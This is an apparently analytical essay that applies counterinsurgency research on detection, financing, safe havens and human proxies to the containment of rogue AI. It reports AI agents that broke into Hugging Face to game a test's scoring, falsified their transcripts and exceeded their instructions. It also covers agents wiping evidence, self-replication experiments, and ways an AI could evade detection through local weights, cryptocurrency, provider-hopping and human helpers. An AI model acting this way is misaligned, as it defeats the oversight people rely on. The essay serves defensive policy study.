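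A month later Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, told a Senate committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007) that the critics had misunderstood how real detection systems work. Taipale agreed that a single test on a whole population would fail. In Taipale's example, a test that was 99.9% accurate would flag about 300,000 innocent Americans to find 3,000 terrorists. But a well-designed system would start with a group in which terrorists were more common, apply several tests in turn, and follow links from confirmed cases to find those it had missed. For instance, sharing a frequent-flyer number may mean nothing, but sharing one with a known terrorist is worth checking. To get around the shortage of past attacks, Taipale suggested looking for the more common activities that precede them, such as identity theft and money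 transfers.

The evidence for this design came from research on models of such systems, and Taipale said the design still needed testing in real ones. Similarly, Abbott Analytics (2010), a data mining blog, accepted that false alarms would overwhelm the usual predictive methods but defended searches for links that were very unlikely to arise by chance. It quoted a data miner at the National Security Agency who expected to be wrong 99% of the time and considered that far better than guessing.

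The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since both treated following links from known suspects as central. Neither had results that could settle the dispute. Harper (2007) told senators in written answers that secrecy made it hard to know which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

There is even less evidence on profiling in counterinsurgency. Taipale describes how British forces in Northern Ireland watched the side roads near a roadblock to see who turned off, and how Israeli checkpoints use a second team to watch for people avoiding the first. Both tactics are meant to make people who are hiding do something visible. Taipale gives no figures for how many insurgents they caught, or how many innocent drivers turned off for other reasons.

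Applying any of this to AI is inference. Examples for training a detector are scarce here too, though developers can produce more by testing their models. The July attack on Hugging Face supplied many, but those agents hardly tried to hide from people, so a detector trained on their behaviour might catch only careless systems. Following links looks more promising, because accounts run by one AI may share keys, code or a means of payment. OpenAI also discovered its own part in the July attack this way.

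### Which traces outsiders could look for

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether people outside the AI companies could detect a system that had escaped human control. They wrote the study in twelve weeks for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, using published research and 14 interviews with specialists in security, AI and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). Some of the interviewees, who all spoke on condition of anonymity, doubted that methods designed for human adversaries would work against AI at all.

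The study considers two threat models. In the first, an AI agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to something important, such as military supply chains, and the agent gradually exceeds its role while offering plausible explanations. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second more urgent because it requires no new capability. It is also harder to detect from outside because the agent's access is authorized.

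They list 12 observable traces and rate each for how feasible it is to detect and how much it would be worth.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its goal requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
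| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across computers | Low (high if regulators grant access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code stores, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security of the companies that supply AI tools | Medium | Medium |
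| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as replaying training data | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already searched for the first trace. It examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of what it calls scheming. The monthly number rose nearly fivefold, though some of that rise may be because more people used AI and posted what it did. Finding bad behaviour in conversations and logs also falls short of finding an AI that operates on its own.

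Bollinger and colleagues rank traffic to inference providers as the best structural detection point because advanced models need hardware that few companies operate on a large scale. According to one interviewee, a standard setup needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and some designs need 72 or more. An agent can keep its files and tools on an ordinary laptop, but if it relies on a frontier model, it has to send a request to one of those companies for each step of its reasoning. It can disguise its other activity more easily than it can avoid these connections.

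There is less evidence for the ranking than the study's summary suggests. One cybersecurity director supplied the description "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", and only four of the 14 interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure. Bollinger and colleagues also say that so many legitimate developers send traffic to these providers that volume alone is of little use for detection. The base-rate problem therefore remains, and most of the records that would help solve it belong to private companies. Some business customers can have the logging of their questions and answers switched off.

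Timing ranks last because it is easy to fake. An agent on one code-sharing site worked for 56 hours without a break, and a search for hours no person could work would have caught it. But all three experts interviewed about behaviour doubted that this would work against a capable system. One recalled that human attackers learned to randomise their timing once defenders started looking for regularity. Another expected a rogue AI to work only during office hours. The third thought there might be no difference to hide, because an agent with no deadline could work at an ordinary pace.

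Detection weakens most when an agent runs from locally stored weights on hardware its operator controls, because no inference provider sees its reasoning and no cloud company has billing records for it. The machine's operating system can record what the agent does, but investigators need access to the machine to read those records. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that almost no traces are visible from outside, apart from things like flaws the agent introduces into public code. They note that a report from someone who dealt with the agent might be the only sign of its activity. Interviewees were somewhat reassured that models that run on cheap consumer machines are weak. That reassurance would not apply to an AI running on rented or stolen data-centre hardware, though the hardware's owner might notice it.

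None of these methods had been tested on a real incident. The study appeared on 23 June 2026, about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and says that no real case had been confirmed. The attack is an extreme example of one of the study's signals, a mismatch between effort and goal, because hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test. But matches are easy to find afterwards, as Asher's list showed. The study's preferred signal would have missed the attack, because the agents did their reasoning on OpenAI's own computers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, a report in a small trade outlet, dates the agents' first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May. If that is right, the early signs were mixed for two months with the routine probing that any large website receives.

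### Why the culprit matters

Once a search or a tip has found something real, the defender still has to work out what it is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that shows how much depends on the answer. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, participants played senior American officials advising the president. RAND ran the scenario four times from spring 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 players each time.

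Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation. Waiting had risks too, because uncertainty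 about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive action.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For other measures, they wanted tools that could quickly trace an agent to its origin or owner and tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

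This is evidence of what a group of informed people would want in a crisis, but not of which responses would work. RAND counted 33 analysts and 17 current or former government officials among the 50 players. Players also received the answer at the start of the second turn, so they never had to establish it themselves.

### Telling a rogue AI from a person using one

Bollinger and colleagues argue that when AI may be involved in a cyberattack, investigators must work out what kind of event they are looking at before they ask the usual question of who did it. The same activity could come from a misaligned system, a system that a person has hijacked, a system working normally in unusual circumstances, or a stunt to attract attention. For example, people were running or directing many of the accounts on one social network supposedly reserved for AI agents. There is little data on how attacks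 involving AI differ from others, because security teams don't need to know whether AI was involved to stop an attack, and they seldom record it.

Most of the proposed signs show only that an AI took part. An AI that a criminal tells to rob a company may leave the same over-thorough work as one acting alone. A criminal with a capable model could also steal passwords instead of buying them, so the lack of a trail in criminal markets, which one interviewee suggested as a sign of a rogue AI, would not distinguish the two. Another proposed sign is that the intruder repairs the flaw it came in through. Criminal hackers have long done this to keep out rivals, although Bollinger and colleagues say it has no direct human equivalent.

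The better evidence is what the people responsible for an AI told it to do and whether they could stop it. Investigators need to know both before calling the AI rogue. Developers, inference providers and the organisations that deploy agents hold the records. Without those records, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) could report on 20 July only that an AI agent had powered the attack on Hugging Face. A criminal gang could have used an agent in the same way. OpenAI's internal records later showed that the agents had gone far beyond their instructions.

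Motive can also help. The July agents were mainly looking for information on how a test was scored, which would have been of little use to a thief. But an agent's own account of its motives is weak evidence. The July agents falsified some of their transcripts, and agents in the British government's trials wiped evidence of their attacks. Bollinger and colleagues cite a milder case from a research project, in which an agent publishing a phone app invented a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the real one. The operators found out only when they read the logs afterwards.

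Investigators should give most weight to records that the agent could not have written or changed. Bollinger and colleagues note that monitoring built into the core of a machine's operating system can resist tampering even if an agent alters its own logs. An agent with full control of the machine might still defeat this monitoring, so copies of the records kept elsewhere are safer. Records from the victim, the cloud company and the bank provide an independent check, because an agent that has falsified its own transcript would have to break into several other organisations to make their records agree with it.

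People have reasons to mislead investigators too. A government that had launched an attack could blame a runaway model, and a company that had lost control of its model could blame hackers. The RAND players' answers suggest that a rogue AI might also gain from planting evidence against a foreign state, because the suspicion could keep two governments from cooperating against it.

The certainty a defender needs depends on what it plans to do. No-regret measures can begin on a suspicion, and so can suspending a single account, because the provider can restore it the next day. Taipale wanted data-mining results to serve only as grounds for further investigation, not to trigger serious consequences automatically. Matching an attack to a particular model would be far from enough to justify military retaliation, because the match would not show who, if anyone, had ordered the attack. It also would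 not show how many other copies remained undetected.

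## Cutting off money, computing power and safe havens

Once a defender has confirmed a threat, it can try to cut off the resources the threat depends on, even before finding every part of it. Governments have long tried to deny insurgents money and safe havens. How well this works depends largely on where the money comes from and how easily the group can replace it.

### How al-Qaeda in Iraq paid for its war

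Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept ledgers. Local militiamen found one set on a hard drive during a raid, and a Marine patrol found another in a ditch. RAND (2016) used more than 140 of the group's documents to study how it ran itself between 2005 and 2010, during which it took the name Islamic State of Iraq.

From June 2005 to May 2006, the group's administration in Anbar, a province in western Iraq, took in nearly $4.5 million, or about $373,000 a month. Just over half came from selling what appear to be stolen goods, such as construction equipment, generators and electrical cable. About a fifth was cash that local units sent up to the provincial administration. Donations made up only about 5%, so a campaign against foreign donors would have reduced the administration's income very little. News reports often described oil as the group's main source of money, but it hardly appears in these accounts,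 though the group may have recorded oil income elsewhere. In the second half of 2006, the administration's income rose to about $860,000 a month.

The money came in unevenly, with $150 one week in November 2005 and more than $100,000 the next. RAND's *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010), an earlier study of the Anbar records, found that administrators kept little cash on hand. It also found about one additional attack for every $2,700 they sent to a local unit. Seizing $2,700 would not necessarily have prevented an attack, because administrators may have sent more money to units that were already planning more attacks.

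American forces, Iraqi troops and Sunni militias later drove the group out of Anbar, and it fell back on the area around Mosul in the north. An official there listed the group's sources of income in a letter to its leaders. It took a cut of building contracts, usually 8 to 10%, and collected money from fuel stations, haulage firms and flour mills. Press reports still described similar extortion in 2010 and 2011. The group had lost its western territory and most of the income that came with it, so it found other businesses to extort. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022) cites research that found a similar change among Mexican drug cartels, which moved into large-scale oil theft when the government attacked their main trade.

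### When a loss of income reduces violence

Ledgers show where a group's money came from, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened with less of it, because income affects fighting and fighting also affects income. Economists therefore look for changes in income caused by something other than the fighting, such as world markets.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how changes in commodity prices affected violence in Colombia. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, violence also rose in the oil region. They argue that lower wages left coffee workers with less to lose by joining an armed group, while oil money swelled local government budgets and so gave armed groups more to steal. They found the same difference between farming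 and natural resources across six other sectors.

These two results have conflicting implications for a government trying to cut off rebels' funding. Taking away money that rebels can seize may reduce violence, but a measure that also makes the district poorer may give them recruits. The wider evidence is also unsettled. Researchers have published more than 350 studies of commodity prices and civil conflict since 2002, and some of the best known contradict each other.

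Limodio's study of Pakistan examines funding more directly. Muslims give a religious donation called zakat around Ramadan, and Pakistan collects part of it through a 2.5% levy on bank deposits. The levy applies only to Sunni Muslims whose deposits exceed a threshold, which the government sets by the price of silver. When silver prices rise, so does the threshold, and fewer people pay the levy and they give more to charities of their own choosing. Several extremist groups have had legal charities, so some of this money probably reaches them. The world price of silver has nothing to do with policing in Pakistan, so changes in it provide a useful natural experiment.

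Limodio followed 1,750 cities from 1970 to 2018. When silver rose from its average of $9 an ounce to about $16, the average donation in a Sunni district rose from about $55 to $60. The probability of an attack in a Sunni-majority city rose by about half a percentage point during the month when Ramadan began and the month after, a large change compared with the average of about 0.75% for any city in any month. Bombings and armed assaults increased, but cheaper attacks such as stabbings and kidnappings did not. The effect was three to six times as large in cities where many charities dealt in cash. Extra money did not bring in recruits, but it led to more attacks where online recruitment was already heavy.

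The result depends on groups having difficulty saving money or moving it around the country. Otherwise, donations in one city during Ramadan would have no particular connection with attacks there a few weeks later. Limodio could not observe any donation reaching a bomber, and warns that the findings are specific to Pakistan. Still, the results are consistent with the Anbar ledgers, which show that administrators spent most of what they received. Cutting income seems to work best against a group that spends money as it arrives and has nothing else nearby to steal.

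We can only infer whether a rogue AI would be such a group. It could probably send digital money between countries in minutes, which would remove the difficulty that tied attacks to donations in Pakistan. But server rent would be a fixed cost that guerrillas don't have. A fighter who goes unpaid for a month can live with relatives and come back later. If the AI couldn't pay its rent, its servers would be shut off, and although its files might survive in storage, it wouldn't be running to earn the next payment.

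### What a rogue AI would have to pay for

METR described the best-known version of this problem, which it called rogue replication, in 2024. In this scenario, AI agents outside human control would earn or steal money, spend it on compute, run more copies of themselves and use those copies to earn more. One source of income METR considered was a 5% share of business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier or a manager to trick a company into sending them money. METR concluded that authorities would find it impractical to shut down copies running in hidden clusters of machines, but it gave the scenario lower priority than other threats.

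AI developers have also given autonomous replication a lower priority. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, notes that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a category of risks that the company studies but that no longer hold up a release.

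An income of $1 million a month could pay for about 1,700 agents, somewhat more than joined the message board in the July attack. This assumes that renting one data-centre chip costs $2 an hour and that a server with eight chips could run 20 agents at once. Running such a server all month would cost about $11,700, so $1 million would pay for about 86 servers, or 688 chips. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's Anbar administration could have rented just over 70 such servers with its income in late 2006.

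The number of copies depends on how many chips each one needs. A system that needs 72 chips would cost about $105,000 a month, so the same income would pay for nine copies. A small model that fits on one chip would cost about $1,460 a month, so the income would pay for nearly 700. If rental prices doubled, the number of copies would halve in every case.

An operation of 86 servers is too small for a large cloud company to notice from its electricity bill. But as a single customer spending $12 million a year, it would be familiar to the company's sales staff. If it spread the work over many accounts, each would look like an ordinary start-up, but each would also need its own identity and means of payment, and any shared detail could link them.

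The income would be visible too. Stealing $12 million a year would create victims, most of whom could complain to their banks. Honest work would attract fewer complaints, but it would take longer to build up, and customers paying that much usually want to meet someone in person. A rogue AI might also run on stolen compute and do without income. That would leave no payments to trace, but the owner of the hardware could notice and switch it off.

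### What AI systems have managed so far

Researchers have mostly tested the steps of replication one at a time. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses 86 tasks to test whether models can obtain resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, set them up on new compute and stay there. The five models tested could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks at financial firms and some other companies, and to set up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving fast.

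Later in 2025 the AI Security Institute ran the tests on newer models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the five best models were strongest at getting money and compute, and weaker at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, and the institute warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

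In May 2026, Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it running. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download and run on a single chip, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Both were copying Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

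The copies could then make copies. In a single demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from one instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Low rates would matter less to an agent that could try hundreds of targets. It could have trouble finding them, though, since Air and colleagues supplied undefended machines that already had the expensive chips installed.

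More recent work by Anthropic suggests that the chips may matter less than people assumed. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model of 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match them by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. A program that spread this way would grow slowly, taking days to double, but it wouldn't depend on a hosting provider, so nobody could stop it by closing an account.

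The tests were easier than a real attack would be. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the model controlling the experiments ran on other hardware, so the devices were not doing the difficult reasoning themselves. This is a serious objection to the word "self-replicating". The forecast for small models also relies on a trend continuing, though that trend has been steep. Even if the forecast's timing is somewhat off, a plan that relies only on watching data centres could soon have a gap in it.

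A review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It contrasts *RepliBench* with a study by Pan and colleagues, in which a model that already had access to another machine copied itself there in 70% of trials. Both date from 2025, so the rating doesn't reflect newer experiments, but the review's main criticism still applies to them. No published test has shown an AI keep replicating without help through all the obstacles it would really face, such as getting resources, avoiding detection and expanding its compute. The evidence is weakest on money. Passing a simplified test of earning does not show that an agent can find customers, deal with complaints and pay the rent every month.

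### Whether compute is the easiest thing to block

Many people who think rogue replication is unlikely argue that an AI would have trouble buying or renting compute. It could do much of its other business under a false name with strangers who don't care who it is, but a few companies own most of the powerful hardware, and they could ask every large customer for proof of identity. *RepliBench* offers some support for this argument, since identity checks were among the few things that stopped the models it tested.

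The objection to customer checks is that they stop only an AI that becomes a customer. An AI could steal compute instead, or a person might sign up on its behalf, knowingly or not. The small models in the Anthropic and Palisade experiments need little hardware, or no rented hardware. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents used a sandbox that someone else had already rented from Modal, so Modal could have checked that customer's identity and found nothing wrong.

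These replies show that blocking purchases would not end the threat, but it could still weaken the AI. Stolen machines are less reliable than rented ones because their owners can take them back once they notice the theft. An AI limited to small models and unreliable hardware would be less capable than one with 86 servers, and it would have to commit more break-ins, each of which could expose it. Similarly, insurgents who lose a steady income usually survive, but they may have to take risks they could previously avoid.

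**Identity checks by cloud companies** would probably give the most protection for the effort if they applied only to customers who spend above a set amount. A threshold of $10,000 a month would cover any account running a full eight-chip server around the clock at $2 per chip per hour, while exempting students and hobbyists. It would miss an account that rented one chip. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. Companies that already check identities do so mostly to prevent fraud, so their checks are mostly not aimed at an AI that pays its bills.

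**Payment screening** has a firmer legal basis, because banks have had to identify their customers for decades. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines agents that pay for their own upkeep, observes that whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, with no need for a verified human identity. Some services that sell access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency, some cloud services are starting to, and new payment systems let software make purchases without a person approving them. An agent could therefore earn, save and spend without opening a bank account.

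Lawmakers have covered part of this route. Since the end of 2024, European Union rules have required cryptocurrency exchanges to pass on the names of senders and recipients, and a 2025 American law made issuers of stablecoins (digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar) subject to anti-money-laundering rules. Neither measure reveals who is behind two private wallets that deal directly with each other. But most cryptocurrency transactions are public, so once a single wallet is known to belong to the AI, anyone can follow where its money went. Issuers can also often freeze stablecoins held in a private wallet. The company that takes payment for compute may therefore be the most practical place for a check, since it knows both the wallet and what the customer bought.

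*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments **track high-end AI chips** by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the chips. It compares this with controls on uranium, and its main concern is smuggling to terrorists and hostile states. It describes the location feature as a manageable technical task, but considers enforcement, such as checking that old chips have been scrapped, much harder. Tracking would do very little against a rogue AI that rents computing power, because a chip in a Virginia data centre would report the same location whoever was using it. It would help mainly against a hidden data centre built with diverted chips, which is a project for a government or a rich accomplice more than for an AI on its own.

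### Agents that need only an account

An agent that pays an inference provider for its reasoning doesn't need model weights or servers with special chips, but the provider can stop it by closing its account.

But if one provider closed the agent's account, the agent could easily open another elsewhere and give the same notes to a different model. Its continuity lies in its files and not in any particular model, as it did on the July message board, where new agents carried on the work of those that had ended. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so if the strictest refused the agent, it would go to a less strict one. Opening an account usually requires far less than renting a server. Often an email address and a way to pay are enough, although some developers ask for identity documents before they allow access to their most capable models.

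Providers of computing power could cap what an unverified customer can spend in a month and raise the cap after an identity check, as banks do with new accounts. Most customers would lose nothing, and an unidentified agent could rent less computing power. It would help more if providers told each other which accounts they had closed and why, since otherwise an agent that loses one account can open another at a company that doesn't know about the closure. Sharing this information raises privacy and competition law problems, and mistakes would shut innocent customers out of several services at once.

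### Safe havens and sponsors

A safe haven is a place, legal or technical, where the authorities cannot or will not act. James Fearon and David Laitin found that civil wars since 1945 had broken out mainly where conditions such as poverty, weak government and rough terrain favoured guerrillas. Ethnic or religious diversity predicted them poorly. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND later compared how 89 insurgencies ended. Insurgents with a sanctuary did better than those without one, and those who lost a foreign state's support usually went on to lose the war. Both studies are weaker evidence than the study of silver prices in Pakistan, because they compare countries and because sponsors may abandon groups that are already losing.

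Al-Qaeda in Iraq's history fits this pattern. By late 2008, the area around Mosul was its last refuge in Iraq. RAND describes a much reduced organisation that survived there by extortion until the Syrian civil war gave it somewhere else to fight. The group sent men into Syria in 2011, later returned to Iraq in force, and took Mosul in 2014.

For an AI, the equivalent of a mountain hideout would be a country whose government does not answer requests from abroad. Criminal hackers already work from such countries, but a rogue AI would also need hardware there, and poor countries with weak governments have few advanced chips. Export controls and chip tracking are therefore more useful here than against someone renting computing power in Virginia. They could keep the places that are hardest to police from acquiring a lot of computing power. They would not help against a rich country with many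 data centres that chose not to cooperate, or against an AI small enough to run on household devices, which are everywhere.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that governments at war may rush unreliable AI systems into use, and that fragile states may give AI systems jobs that officials can no longer do. Outsiders would then find it harder to see that a system was out of control, work out who was responsible and intervene. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their argument. It also depends on such states getting very capable AI, and better monitoring could offset some of the effect.

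A government might also deliberately protect a rogue AI that was making money for it or attacking a rival, much as states sponsor guerrilla groups. Guerrillas may have their own weapons and refuse to leave when a sponsor loses patience, but a government that hosts an AI's servers can cut the power. Other states could therefore bargain with or threaten the sponsor, and could offer help with the AI in return for access to the machines. They would have to act while the sponsor still controlled all the hardware, because cutting the power there would not stop copies that had already moved to other countries.

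## Stopping it from recruiting human helpers

A rogue AI that could not pass an identity check might pay someone to pass it. People can also collect parcels, sign leases and plug in machines, which software cannot do alone. Someone who carries out such tasks for a hidden principal, knowingly or not, is a human proxy. Insurgents and terrorists have long depended on proxies, and research on how these groups find and manage them suggests where a defender could interfere.

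### How covert groups choose recruits

A rebel commander wants recruits who can fight, will stay and do not work for the police, but a volunteer could be lying about all three. Weinstein (2005), in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, argues that money makes good recruits harder to identify. In *Varieties of Rebellion*, Weinstein divides recruits into investors, who accept hardship now for a later reward, and consumers, who want a quick gain. Recruits know which they are, but the commander does not. A group with diamonds or a foreign patron can pay its fighters, which attracts consumers. A poor group can offer only promises, which are most believable to people who share its religion, ethnicity or ideology, and the danger puts off most other people.

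Weinstein expects rich groups to be less disciplined and to abuse civilians more, based on interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians in three countries. A Ugandan villager described rebels who punished their own men for misconduct, while a villager in Mozambique said rebels took all his family's food. But wars differ in many ways besides how rich the rebels are. Committed fighters also do not guarantee success. Among rebel groups active between 1989 and 2011, those that relied more on ideology to recruit did no better than those that relied on material rewards.

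A rich group may also be able to avoid the problem by paying too little to attract people who want money. RAND's 2010 study of the Anbar records found that al-Qaeda in Iraq paid an average member's household about $1,300 a year, roughly a fifth of what an ordinary household in the province earned.

Recruiters also risk letting in informers. In *The recruiter's dilemma*, Hegghammer (2013) studied al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia, which operated from 2002 to 2006 against a much stronger police force. Hegghammer argues that its recruiters looked for signs that a genuine recruit could give but an impostor could not. Anyone could praise Osama bin Laden, so recruiters needed stronger evidence, such as having fought in a foreign war, which demanded great sacrifice. At least 38 of the 69 best-known members had fought in one.

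Veterans had nothing to show that proved they had fought, so recruiters steered the conversation to the war and listened for names, weapons and songs that an outsider would not know. A veteran could also vouch for a friend. Those who passed might then have to lend a car to a wanted man or live full-time in a training camp, where an informer would find it hard to keep up the pretence. Most of this recruiting happened at private gatherings. The group published constantly on the internet, but Hegghammer found no case of it recruiting anyone there, and its leaders apologised to people who volunteered online.

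No recruiter left a first-hand account, so Hegghammer relied mainly on obituaries in the group's magazines and interviews that the Saudi government televised. Veterans may also have been common in the group simply because they were keener to join. Groups don't always want experienced fighters. Perkoski and Worsnop (2025), in *Veterans, Novices, and Patterns of Rebel Recruitment*, argue that veterans have serious drawbacks and are most useful when a group is building itself up, changing how it fights or competing with rivals.

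A recruiter can learn more by asking the neighbours. *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* (Forney, 2015) found that militia leaders in Sierra Leone with access to civilian gossip could keep opportunists out even when most volunteers were opportunists. The research included interviews with more than 150 former members of three militias, as described in *Managing Militias* (Forney, 2014). These militias fought the rebels and could ask openly, but a group in hiding would give itself away if it asked a whole village about each recruit.

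### Whether poverty supplies the recruits

Governments often pay for job schemes in the belief that men with work will not fight. In the simplest version of the theory, each potential rebel has a wage above which he would rather work, and he joins the rebels if the going wage is lower than that. Higher wages should therefore mean fewer fighters, and higher unemployment should mean more attacks.

In Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, higher employment went with more violence, which contradicts this. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) compared surveys of unemployment with military records of attacks, including nearly 150,000 incidents in Iraq. The result was weaker in Afghanistan than in the Philippines, but the combined data from the three countries ruled out the predicted link with 99.95% confidence. Berman and colleagues suggest that informers cost less in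 hard times, or that checkpoints reduce both violence and trade, but their data cannot separate these explanations. The data also cover attacks, not recruitment, so poverty could still have produced recruits whom the rebels did not need.

India's rural employment guarantee offers every rural household 100 days of paid public work a year. It started in the poorest districts in 2006, which let researchers compare districts that narrowly qualified for an early start with those that narrowly missed it. In *Guns and butter?*, Khanna and Zimmermann found about 914 more deaths from the Maoist insurgency in the following year. Police started more of the attacks, and most of the additional victims were insurgents. In *Fighting Maoist Violence with Promises* (2014), they also found that police captured more Maoists. The scheme had hardly raised incomes by then, so they think the promise of it persuaded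 villagers to help the police.

*(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, 2017) found that the same scheme greatly reduced violence over a longer period. According to UC Merced's *Dasgupta in International Organization* (2017), this happened only where the local state could run the scheme properly. The short-term and long-term findings are compatible, since better information could lead to more raids at first and fewer insurgents later. Neither study counted recruits.

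The best evidence on individual choices comes from Liberia, where Blattman and Annan ran an experiment with farm training and supplies, reported in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016). The sample was 1,123 men, many of them former fighters, in 138 communities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*. When war broke out in a neighbouring country, men offered the programme engaged 24% less with mercenary recruiters, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Blattman and Annan, 2014). The effect was largest among men still waiting for a cash payment. Training without money or supplies seemed to do little.

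*Rebel Recruitment in a Coffee Exporting Economy*, a study of Burundi, measured recruitment directly and found somewhat more of it in villages that had had poor rains, but no effect from past massacres. In Sierra Leone, *Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2008) found some support for every leading theory of why people join. Together, these studies suggest that money affects who accepts a dangerous job, even though a general job scheme is an unreliable way to reduce attacks.

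### The trade-off between control and secrecy

A leader who never checks on recruits cannot tell whether they are stealing, doing nothing or attacking the wrong people. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines how the methods a group uses to supervise its members can also expose it. Police can intercept an instruction, trace a payment or find a written report. A group that avoids instructions, payments and reports is safer, but it has little control over what its members do.

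For example, in February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, wrote to a member of his organisation in Yemen about the accounts the man had sent in. Zawahiri complained that they had no dates. The cell had received $22,301 and spent $10,085 of it on salaries. He asked why it had also bought a fax machine for $470 when it already had two, and he questioned a mobile phone bill of $756 because the accounts listed only $300 for communications. The journalist Alan Cullison found the letter on a computer taken from an al-Qaeda office in Kabul and published it in The Atlantic in 2004.

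Zawahiri had reason to ask, since he suspected the cell was wasting money. But to satisfy him, the man in Yemen would have had to keep dated receipts, itemise his phone calls and send these records across a border. An investigator who obtained that reply would have had the cell's spending, its phone records and a list of the people it paid. Even the letter of complaint showed that the cell existed, roughly what it cost and who supervised it.

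Groups do not always learn from such losses. Spanish and French police used captured papers to plan damaging raids on ETA, the Basque separatist group, and in 1987 the French arrested one of its leaders while he was carrying a chart of the organisation. However, these examples all come from groups that kept written records. A group that managed without them would leave researchers much less to study, so the available evidence may make the trade-off look more severe than it is.

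### Saboteurs hired for a single job

Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe largely avoids the need for loyal recruits. Russian intelligence officers, or middlemen working for them, hire strangers over messaging apps such as Telegram to set a single fire or commit a single act of vandalism. Since they tell these people almost nothing, they lose little when one is arrested.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press used a wider definition that includes hacking and propaganda, and documented 145 incidents between the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the end of 2025. Both counts rely heavily on what officials say, and not every incident involved a hired stranger.

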